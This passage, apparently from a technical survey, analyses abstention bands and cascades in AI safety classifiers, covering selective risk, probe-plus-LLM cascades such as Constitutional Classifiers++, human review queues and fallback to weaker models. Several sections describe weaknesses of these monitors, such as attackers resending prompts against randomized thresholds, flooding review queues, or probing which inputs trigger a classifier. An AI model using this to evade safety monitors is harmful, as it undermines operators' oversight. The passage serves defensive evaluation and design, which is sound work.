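$$R = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g]}{E[g]}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on an input, and *g* is 1 if the classifier makes a decision on the input and 0 if it abstains. If a miss has a loss of 10 and a false positive has a loss of 1, passing everything gives a risk of 0.100, the single threshold gives 0.040 and the band gives 0.013.

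### Settling the abstained inputs

The 32 harmful and 460 benign inputs in the band eventually need a decision. Suppose the second stage fires on all of them, passes all of them, or sends them to a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful inputs (the *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of benign ones (the *specificity*). The cost column uses the earlier values of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false positive, plus 0.1 for each review.

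| Arrangement | Misses | False positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no band | 20 | 198 | 398 |
| Band, fire on all abstentions | 8 | 500 | 580 |
| Band, pass all abstentions | 40 | 40 | 440 |
| Band, reviewer | 11.2 | 63 | 224 |

Firing on every abstained input is the same as setting a single threshold at the band's lower edge, and passing them all is the same as setting it at the upper edge. A single threshold can therefore do anything a fixed default can. In this example, both defaults perform worse than the original threshold.

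Only the reviewer can reduce both kinds of error, and to do so the reviewer must exceed the classifier's own sensitivity (62.5%) and specificity (65.7%) on the inputs in the band. At those rates, the reviewer releases 12 of the 32 harmful inputs and blocks 158 of the 460 benign ones, which brings the totals to the single threshold's 20 misses and 198 false positives. A reviewer with 90% overall accuracy on ordinary traffic might not reach those rates on these harder inputs.

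Some evaluations skip this problem by assuming a perfect reviewer. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) scored toxicity classifiers and human moderators as a joint system, with moderators reviewing between 0.1% and 20% of comments. Its main metric for the joint system, the Oracle-Model Collaborative AUROC, counts every reviewed comment as correctly decided. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, since the reviewer is the same for all of them, but it underestimates the errors to expect in practice. In the invented example, assuming a perfect reviewer would give 8 misses and 40 false positives instead of about 11 and 63.

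Reviewers can't correct the 8 misses and 40 false positives outside the band because they never see those inputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures errors of this kind with an *overconfident error rate*, the share of all test examples that a guard misclassifies with confidence above 90%. If a band had edges at 0.1 and 0.9 on the same scores, all of these errors would fall outside it. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had a low overconfident error rate and a low average ECE. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but had substantially more overconfident errors, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a band will help.

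### Risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for a classifier that abstains on its least confident inputs first. If confidence helps predict which classifications are correct, the curve is low on the left and rises to the classifier's ordinary error rate on the right.

*CorrectGuard* uses the area under this curve (AURC) to compare rankings, but Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. With *N* inputs, an error at rank *r* counts towards the selective risk at every coverage from *r*/*N* upwards. Its contributions to AURC and to the area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC) are

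$$\text{AURC: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC: } \frac{N-r+1}{N^2}$$

With 10,000 inputs ranked by confidence, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. The extra weight in AURC comes from very low coverage, where one error is a large share of the few decided inputs. A safety team may well want to penalise confident errors heavily, but hardly any team would run a classifier that abstains on 99% of its traffic. Traub and colleagues tested 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and on five of them, switching to AUGRC substantially changed how the methods ranked. They do not object to reporting selective risk at a single chosen coverage.

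Both curves also sort by confidence, so they show only bands that are symmetric around 0.5. When misses are worse than false positives, the right band is usually lopsided. A team could choose many pairs of edges that give the same coverage, each with a different mix of errors. Plotting the unconditional miss rate against the lower edge and the false-positive rate against the upper edge shows all of these options.

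### Comparing classifiers at different coverage

A classifier can nearly always reduce its selective risk by abstaining more, so comparing two classifiers at different coverage is a poor way to tell which is better. In Hu's results, for example, Qwen2.5-7B at 50% coverage looked better than Qwen2.5-32B at full coverage, but the larger model did better whenever both had the same coverage.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. They trained a guard model of the same name, with 0.6 billion parameters, to classify every version and to represent versions of the same case similarly. They also added a calibration loss, which compares the model's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions. The loss penalises overconfidence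 twice as heavily as underconfidence.

To test whether the calibration loss helps with deferral, the researchers trained the model with and without it. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold that gave the highest F1 on development data while keeping at least 80% of the decisions. They then applied the thresholds to three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data. *Selective F1* is the F1 on the decisions each model kept.

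| Benchmark | Calibration loss | F1, all inputs | Coverage | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | without | 66.0 | 34.1% | 87.5 |
| ATBench | with | 66.4 | 73.3% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | without | 66.8 | 41.9% | 79.9 |
| PolicyGuardBench | with | 64.8 | 78.4% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | without | 74.8 | 40.7% | 85.4 |
| DynaBench | with | 74.9 | 75.9% | 82.3 |

The model trained without the calibration loss had higher selective F1 on every benchmark, but it kept only 34% to 42% of its decisions, about half of what the developers intended, and would have sent most inputs to review. Pham and colleagues conclude that the calibration loss makes a threshold chosen on development data carry over better to new formats, and the coverage figures support this.

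The test doesn't show which model is better at ranking its own errors. To find out, the researchers would have to compare both models at the same coverage, such as 75%. F1 depends on the share of harmful inputs among the kept decisions as well as on skill, and that share may differ between the two models.

Classifiers with equal coverage can still abstain on different inputs. If a test set combines an easy benchmark with a hard one, a classifier can reach 50% coverage by abstaining on nearly all of the hard one. A simple check is to rank inputs separately within each benchmark. In Hu's tests, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's risk at 50% coverage only from 8.4% to 9.7%.

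### What would the classifier have decided?

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a score that doesn't depend on coverage. This *counterfactual score* is the average score the classifier would have received if it had not been able to abstain. It is useful when someone might rely on the decisions hidden by abstention, for instance if the system falls back on the classifier when the review team is unavailable.

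In one hypothetical example, two classifiers are always right on the easy half of the data. On the hard half, classifier A is right 80% of the time and classifier B 60%. Both abstain on 80% of the hard half.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 97% | 93% |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Classification quality | 66% | 72% |

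A classifier scores higher on *classification quality*, an earlier measure by Condessa and colleagues, when it abstains on inputs it would have got wrong. B scores higher than A because more of B's hidden decisions are wrong. Classification quality is the better measure of whether a classifier abstains on the right inputs, but A is the better choice for a team that may have to use the hidden decisions.

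Developers can calculate their own classifier's counterfactual score because they have its probabilities for abstained inputs, but an outside evaluator who sees only "abstain" can't. With fixed edges, the classifier abstains on the same inputs every time, so the decisions it would have made on them could be arbitrarily bad without changing anything the evaluator sees. Choe and colleagues therefore require *positivity*, which means every input has some chance of getting a visible decision. They suggest that auditors and vendors agree on a minimum chance.

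Suppose the vendor in the invented example reveals a random 10% of the hidden decisions, about 49 of the 492, and 17 are wrong. Each revealed decision represents ten, so the evaluator estimates 170 errors inside the band. Adding the 48 errors outside it gives an estimated 218 errors with no band. For a safety classifier, the vendor should show these decisions only to the evaluator and still send the inputs to the second stage.

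Choe and colleagues use a more precise *doubly robust* estimator:

$$\hat{\psi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{\mu}(x_i) + \frac{1-R_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(x_i)}\big(S_i - \hat{\mu}(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here *μ̂* is a model's prediction of the score on input *xᵢ*, *π̂* is the estimated probability of abstaining on it, *Rᵢ* is 1 if the classifier abstained, and *Sᵢ* is the actual score if the decision is visible. The estimator starts from the predicted scores and uses the visible decisions to correct them. When the researchers used flexible models for *μ̂* and *π̂* in simulations with 2,000 inputs, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the predicted scores alone missed it at least 64% of the time.

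The researchers also compared one image classifier with itself, using confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. The stricter version had a selective score 0.06 higher and coverage 20 points lower, but the estimator correctly found no significant difference in quality. This was partly luck, since the fixed thresholds violated positivity but the classifier happened to perform similarly on the inputs on which either threshold made it abstain.

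### Gaps between groups

Abstaining can raise average accuracy while some groups gain little or even lose accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One was CivilComments, a set of online comments that they grouped by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the inputs they still decided rose on all five datasets. The worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell on CivilComments, and it fell steadily on a dataset of celebrity photos. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model decided only half the inputs, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

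To explain this, Jones and colleagues define an input's *margin* as the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The model abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, the group's accuracy on decided inputs is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Suppose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean of 1, the model's accuracy rises from 84% without abstaining to 96% with τ = 1. In a group with a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the model's confident decisions about that group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

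These rates cover only the inputs that get an automatic decision. As a share of all inputs in the second group, wrong decisions still fall from 69% to 31%, since widening the band can't add errors. But 62% of that group now goes to the second stage, compared with 48% of the first, and anyone in the group who gets an automatic decision has more reason to distrust it.

When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. Training this way requires group labels, which many developers don't have.

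The size of the gap between text and images also depends on how an evaluator measures it. When Na's ResponseGuard abstained on half of its cases, its error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. The difference narrowed slightly, from 4.8 to 4.3 percentage points, but the ratio of the image error rate to the text error rate rose from 1.3 to 2.0.

Abstention can also make some groups wait more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI-assisted decisions on loans and reoffending under UK law. If a model has less data on a group, its predictions for that group may be less certain, so more of its applicants go to slower manual review and depend on the judgement of individual staff. The researchers argue that an uncertainty threshold may therefore lead to unlawful discrimination even though it applies the same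 rule to everyone. They think showing the human the uncertain prediction with a warning is legally safer than withholding it, but say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

In the invented example, the classifier abstains on 4.6% of benign inputs. If 500 of those inputs came from speakers of one dialect and 115 fell in the band, the abstention rate for that group would be 23%, against 3.7% for everyone else. Such gaps don't always appear. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers and abstain on 20% of them. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger year groups to 22–29% for older ones. A team that compares abstention rates by only one characteristic, such as gender, may therefore miss a gap in another.

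### Abstention as a way to deny service

An operator might also create uncertainty on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender can make its model uncertain about these applicants and send them into a review process so demanding that many give up.

The researchers built such an attack, called *Mirage*. It trains the model as usual on ordinary inputs, but on targeted inputs it trains the model towards nearly equal probabilities, with a small bonus ε for the correct class. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 for the other. A safety classifier trained like this would give a targeted benign user a 0.4 probability of harm, which is inside an abstention band from 0.2 to 0.7.

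On a credit dataset, the attack targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so an accuracy audit would have missed it. A calibration audit could have detected it, because the model was right about the targeted people far more often than its confidence implied. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.9% to 2.9% overall, but it was 11% in the confidence range the attack targeted.

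Rabanser and colleagues' defence therefore checks the error in each bin. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the result without revealing the model, and stops the operator from inventing confidence scores. The audit can detect the attack only if its test data include enough of the targeted people. Failing it doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be miscalibrated by accident. The audit took 0.42 seconds per example on the credit data but more than five minutes per image for a larger face model.

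The researchers did not test safety classifiers. The operator of a safety classifier could deny service more simply, by leaving the review queue unanswered. The model would still be perfectly calibrated and pass the audit. The false-positive rate wouldn't show the problem either, because a benign input never counts as a false positive when the classifier abstains on it. Detecting the problem requires data on how many benign users the classifier abstains on and how long they wait.

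### What should an evaluation report?

Six counts are enough to calculate nearly all the rates above. A minimum report adds a comparison without the band and the results after the second stage:

| Figure to report | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Harmful inputs: pass, abstain, fire | 8, 32, 60 |
| Benign inputs: pass, abstain, fire | 9,400, 460, 40 |
| Prevalence in the traffic | 1% |
| Same classifier without a band | 20 misses, 198 false positives |
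| Second stage's sensitivity and specificity on abstained inputs | 90%, 95% |
| Final errors after the second stage | 11 misses, 63 false positives |
| Abstained inputs still waiting after a stated time | not specified |

If prevalence differs between the test set and the traffic, the evaluator should rescale the harmful and benign counts before calculating precision, coverage or selective risk. They should report every conditional rate with its denominator, and compare classifiers at the same coverage or, preferably, at the same abstention rate within each class. They should also report the first two rows separately for each user group the team has reason to worry about, including the number of inputs from each, because a miss rate based on only ten harmful examples isn't useful.

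## What should happen to an abstained input?

When a classifier abstains on the question about the office network, the user is still waiting for an answer. A person could review the request, a stronger model could classify it again, a less capable model could answer it, or the system could apply a fixed default. These second stages differ in speed, cost and the mistakes they tend to make:

| Second stage | Delay | Cost | Typical errors | When the queue is full |
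|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Minutes to days | Highest per input | Misreads the policy, lacks context, disagrees with colleagues | Waits grow until some inputs need a default |
| Stronger classifier | Usually seconds | One extra model call | Overrules correct decisions, shares some of the first classifier's blind spots | Replies slow down until the operator adds computing power |
| Answer from a less capable model | Almost none | Often less than the normal answer | Gives attackers partial help and benign users a worse answer | Rarely a problem, since the model is already serving other users |
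| Fixed default | None | None | Those of a single threshold at one edge of the band | No queue |

A single threshold can do everything a fixed default does, so a fixed default is mainly useful as a fallback when no other second stage is available.

### A stronger classifier

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers pair a probe with a language model that they prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If *f*(*x*) is the probe's score for an input and τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and upper edges, the system's decision is

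$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } f(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{fire} & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The researchers describe two ways to choose the band's edges. The simpler way sets them at equal distances above and below the probe's existing threshold. The researchers call this suboptimal and prefer to choose both edges freely.

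To find good pairs of edges, they start with a band so wide that every input goes to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more inputs from both ends of the score range. Let *L*(*j*) be the error this adds when the probe passes the *j* lowest-scoring inputs, and *R*(*k*) the error it adds when the probe fires on the *k* highest-scoring ones:

$$L(j) = \sum_{\text{lowest } j} \left(\ell_{\text{pass}} - \ell_{\text{LM}}\right), \qquad R(k) = \sum_{\text{highest } k} \left(\ell_{\text{fire}} - \ell_{\text{LM}}\right)$$

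Here ℓ is the loss on an input from passing it, firing on it or following the language model. The choice at one end doesn't affect the other, so the total change is *L*(*j*) + *R*(*k*). After smoothing both curves, the algorithm repeatedly moves whichever edge adds the least error per call saved. Some moves reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some inputs that the language model gets wrong.

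The loss comes from a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. These weights may look too tolerant of attacks, but they apply to rates, and attacks are rare. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, weights of 50 and 5 on the two rates imply that a miss is worse than a false positive by a factor of

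$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a prevalence of 1%, this is about 10, the ratio in the running example. At 0.1%, it is about 100.

The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, have different weaknesses:

| Error rate on test data | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, short harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
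| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error, all test sets | 2.6% | 2.0% |

This may be why the combination can do better than either classifier alone. The cascade with the lowest error sends about 8% of inputs to Flash, although an appendix lists about 3% for the same operating point. The researchers also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. If all inputs were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all, so the 1/50 figure fits the 3% estimate better.

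Deferring more inputs than is optimal raises the error. A wider band replaces the probe's confident decisions with Flash's, and Flash would, for example, fire on more of the harmless security questions. Deferring to a more expensive model doesn't necessarily help. The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the one with Flash at every cost, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning tokens.

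The evidence for these rankings is weak. The error bars are wide and overlap at most operating points, largely because a probe's test error varies with the random starting point of its training. The researchers also swept the thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because only one parameter varied, but it probably makes the best point look slightly better than it is. The rankings also depend on how errors are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the same type of probe had a lower weighted error than Flash (0.88% against 1.32%), so a team that weighted errors this way would have less reason to defer.

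When the budget for calls is fixed, the best pair of edges may use slightly more or less than the budget. The researchers show that a system can meet the budget by choosing at random between two pairs of edges for each input. But an attacker could then resend a prompt until the system chose the more favourable pair. The band with the lowest error needs no randomness, so they recommend fixed edges for defence against misuse.

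### When does a second opinion help?

An uncertain probe doesn't guarantee a useful second opinion. The stronger model may be just as uncertain, or it may be confidently wrong. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore try to predict how much the second stage would improve each decision. For an input *x* with true label *y*, they define the *delegation value* as

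$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{second}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

The two terms are the probabilities that the second stage and the probe give to the correct label. A positive value means the second stage is closer to the truth. This is a single-input version of the difference *e* − *s* that determines whether abstaining is worthwhile.

Two of their examples show how ranking by uncertainty can send the wrong inputs to the second stage. One input was a report on an MRI scan of a wrist, which the probe correctly rated low-stakes with a score of 0.051. The second stage rated it almost certainly high-stakes, so its verdict would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, for a delegation value of −0.95. Ranking by uncertainty still sent the report to the second stage, because it measured how close a score was to the median of all the scores, so even 0.051 could count as uncertain. In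 the other example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe gave this a confident low-stakes rating, so ranking by uncertainty did not send it to the second stage, which would have corrected the mistake, for a delegation value of about 1.

The delegation value depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new input. Pona and colleagues therefore train another probe on the same activations to predict the delegation value, using labelled examples that both models have already scored. The system calls the second stage if the prediction exceeds a threshold, which they set with a statistical test called Learn-then-Test. This rule no longer produces an abstention band, because an input with a 0.05 probability of harm may go to the second stage while one with a 0.40 probability does not.

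They tested the method on four datasets whose labels distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes content, which is not the same as harmful and benign:

- Anthropic HH (conversations about online harm)
- MTSamples (clinical notes)
- MTS-Dialog (conversations between doctors and patients)
- ToolACE (AI systems using tools)

The strong second stage was Gemma 3 27B, which was much more accurate than the probe. When up to 35% of inputs could be sent to it, choosing them by predicted delegation value scored 4.0 points higher in area under the ROC curve and 2.8 points higher in accuracy than ranking them by uncertainty.

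Another experiment used a weak second stage, the one-billion-parameter Llama model whose activations the probe reads. On its own, this model did worse than the probe. The new method still found inputs where the weak model could correct the probe, and at a 35% budget it beat ranking by uncertainty by 4.4 points in area under the ROC curve and 6.6 points in accuracy. When allowed a larger budget, the new method still sent only about 35% of inputs to the weak model. The uncertainty method used all of an 80% budget and got worse results.

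The next table shows the average delegation value at a 20% budget, for all inputs and for those that each method selected:

| Dataset | Strong: all | Strong: by predicted value | Strong: by uncertainty | Weak: all | Weak: by predicted value | Weak: by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MTSamples | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
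| MTS-Dialog | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| ToolACE | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

With the strong model, selecting by uncertainty picked slightly better inputs from two of the datasets, but it divided the budget between datasets poorly. It sent 35% of the ToolACE inputs, where the average gain was small, and only 11% of the Anthropic HH inputs, where the gain was largest. The new method sent 8% of the ToolACE inputs and 32% of the Anthropic HH inputs.

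A quota can do harm even when the inputs are ranked perfectly. If the system must call the weak model on every input and accept its verdicts, it performs as badly as the weak model alone. This is another reason to treat review capacity as a maximum. Averaging the two models' scores, as the uncertainty method did in the main comparison, limits the damage from bad calls, but the system still spends compute on them. When both methods combined the scores in the same way, the new method still did better at most low and moderate budgets.

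The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its extra probe was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test, while the main probe was trained only on synthetic examples. Some of the gain may come from this data, and retraining the main probe on it would make the comparison fairer. The delegation value weights misses and false positives equally, so a team that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false positive would have to change the weights.

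### Escalating everything suspicious

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which the first classifier can pass an exchange or escalate it but cannot fire. In effect, the abstention band has a lower edge but no upper edge, so even an exchange that looks almost certainly harmful is escalated.

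The first stage of the final system is a probe that monitors the conversation as Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also classifies the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's logit therefore still affects the decision after the larger model runs. If the probe's logit is 4 and the larger model's is −4, the combined logit is 0.4, still slightly on the harmful side.

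The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it escalated, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high.

The cost depends mostly on the first stage, which has to examine everything. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If a second-stage call costs 1, the average cost per exchange was

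$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounted for about 77% of it. Replacing this model with a probe, which costs almost nothing, made the system about 8 times cheaper. The table gives the computing cost of each system relative to Anthropic's previous one:

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 |
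| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 |

The last system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the single classifier. A factor of 3 in that reduction came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model rather than from the cascade.

The cost rule explains why a team might remove the upper edge. The edge is at 1 − *A*/*F*, which is 0.999 if a second model call (*A*) costs a thousandth as much as wrongly refusing a user (*F*). Very few inputs score higher, so sending them to the second stage as well adds little to the total cost. With human reviewers, *A* is much larger, so letting the classifier fire by itself saves more.

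### Human reviewers

People can review only a tiny share of a popular chat model's traffic. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and a review takes three minutes. Reviewing 5.5% of the exchanges would take 2,750 hours a day, or about 340 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 0.05% would take 25 hours. So it may make sense to have a model settle most abstentions and people review only the cases that remain doubtful, or appeals.

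Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach their capacity. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from arrival to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where μ is the number of inputs the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle 20 per hour takes an average of 12 minutes to settle an input when 15 arrive per hour, and an hour when 19 arrive. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing. A team that sets its band to keep reviewers fully occupied will therefore have long delays even on normal days.

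Bachar and colleagues tested whether a correctness model can choose which of a language model's moderation verdicts to escalate. The language model could answer "yes" or "no", or say that either the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. The correctness model used these answers along with the verdict's token probabilities and the language model's stated confidence. Under their scheme, senior reviewers receive the cases with too little evidence, while gaps in the policy lead to changes in the guidelines or more training.

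On a set of English texts, the reported cost for GPT-4o mini was \$127 with no escalation, \$132 with the best simple measure of uncertainty and \$38 with the correctness model. Results on short videos in 12 languages were mixed. The cost fell from \$42 to \$22 for GPT-4o mini but rose from \$42 to \$47 for Qwen3-32B.

However, the cost formula seems to exaggerate these savings. Let *m* be the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues charge *m* for each error the system accepts, *r* for each correct verdict it escalates, and *r* − *m* for each error it escalates. Escalating an error already removes its cost from the total, so subtracting *m* again counts the same saving twice.

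The published figures are enough to estimate the effect. The test set contained 150 errors, and the ratio of review cost to error cost was the 0.64 given earlier. The figures for GPT-4o mini then imply these results:

| Policy | Escalated | Errors among them | Reported cost | Cost with each catch counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 0 | \$127 | \$127 |
| Best simple uncertainty measure | 331 | about 103 | \$132 | about \$219 |
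| Correctness model | 148 | about 100 | \$38 | about \$123 |

The correctness model still finds nearly as many errors as the simple measure with fewer than half the reviews, but it saves only about 3% compared with never escalating. By the same calculation, escalation with the correctness model would cost more than no escalation for the other six language models tested on the texts. Review is so expensive that, at a ratio of 0.64, escalation is worthwhile only if at least 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. Escalation could still be worthwhile for a safety classifier, because a missed attack may cost far more than a lost customer.

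The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they missed 10 of the 100 errors, the cost for GPT-4o mini would be about \$131, more than with no escalation. Disagreements between raters and experts in the DICES data suggest that reviewers may miss a larger share on borderline content.

Teams can arrange the work to reduce such mistakes. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes several ways to combine raters with a language model:

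- The model can filter a queue that consists mostly of harmless content. It needs high recall so that violations still reach a person, and high specificity so that it removes enough of the rest.
- The model and a person can rate the same content. If they disagree and the model is confident enough, one or more additional people rate it.
- If users appeal against the model's verdict, the appeal should not go back to the same model.

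Having two people review every input doubles the workload. Adding a second review only when the first reviewer disagrees with the model takes less work, but it can't catch a mistake that the reviewer and the model both make.

A model can also prepare cases for reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that settle easy cases automatically and give human experts reasons in hard ones, for instance by highlighting the relevant policy clauses. This saves the reviewer from searching a long rulebook, but a persuasive, wrong explanation may mislead them. A team could check for this by hiding the explanation in a random sample of cases and comparing verdicts reached with and without it.

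### An answer from a less capable model

Blocking an abstained request leaves a benign user without help, and answering it in full may help an attacker. Sending the request to a less capable model is a compromise, because that model can still explain to a student how networks work but may be less useful to a skilled intruder.

When a safeguard blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system by default runs the request again on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by Constellation Research. The system also displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable's safeguards block, including most biology questions.

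Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 describes a similar default, automatic switching, which users can turn off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and users can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model themselves.

These documents describe what happens after a safeguard flags or blocks a request. They don't mention a middle range of probabilities or a second threshold, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic uses an abstention band. A developer could still use the same action for abstained inputs and refuse outright only when the probability is above the band's upper edge.

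The cost rule shows how wide such a band should be. Suppose the weaker answer costs a benign user a fifth as much as a refusal, and gives an attacker 30% of the help that a full answer would. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 10, the cost of abstaining is 0.2 for a benign input and 3 for a harmful one. The edges are then

$$l = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 10 - 3} \approx 0.028, \qquad u = \frac{1 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2 + 3} \approx 0.21$$

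The network question, at 0.40, would still trigger a refusal. If the weaker model gave an attacker only 10% of the help, the upper edge would rise to 0.44 and the student would get an answer. The developer therefore has to measure both how often the classifier is wrong and how much the weaker model helps an attacker.

Users also need to know when they have been switched to another model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI researchers had complained about hidden limits on Fable 5. One of them, Nathan Lambert, objected to losing access to a leading model in an "under the table fashion". WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made its safeguards for frontier AI development visible, so that flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Hiding the switch makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers the classifier.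 But a benign researcher may mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger model's best, and so has no reason to report a false positive.

Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage probing. According to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, users pay for a request that the biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) or frontier AI development classifiers block before any output appears. Requests that other classifiers block before any output are free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates were lowest in these three categories as of September 2026. Limiting the charge to them makes sense, because a benign user who is wrongly blocked and charged loses money as well as an answer.

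### When the second stage is unavailable

Even a well-staffed team needs a rule for handling abstained inputs when the queue is full or a model call fails. Passing everything in the band would let an attacker flood the queue with borderline prompts and then get a harmful one through. Firing on everything in the band would prevent that, but during a flood it would also block benign users whose requests fell in the band.

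A better fallback is the single threshold from the cost rule, 0.091 in the running example. An attacker who floods the queue still benefits, because prompts scoring just below 0.091 then pass without review. The team can limit this by capping abstained inputs per account and reserving part of the queue for the highest-stakes inputs.

The fallback should also apply to inputs that have waited too long. A student who gets an answer the next day may already have handed in the coursework, so even a correct review can have the same effect as a refusal. The time limit can vary with the product. A chat user may leave after a minute, but a moderation team can hide a doubtful post for an hour and restore it with little harm.

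## What can a few labelled examples establish about a band?

A team that adds a band to an existing classifier may have only a few dozen labelled inputs from its own product, because someone has to read and judge each one. People use the term "few-shot calibration" for several different things a team can do with them:

- It can fit a probability map or choose the band's edges.
- It can train the detector further on the examples, which changes its scores.
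- It can put the examples in a guard model's prompt, which also changes the scores.

A team can estimate something about the band only by using its labelled examples to fit a map or choose edges. Using them for further training or prompting may produce a better detector, but it also changes the scores, so the old edges no longer apply. In Hu's tests, even swapping the letters of two answer options changed a model's error rates. The team also needs separate labelled examples to measure how often the detector errs on new inputs, because it has already learned from the ones used for training or prompting.

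### Adapting the detector

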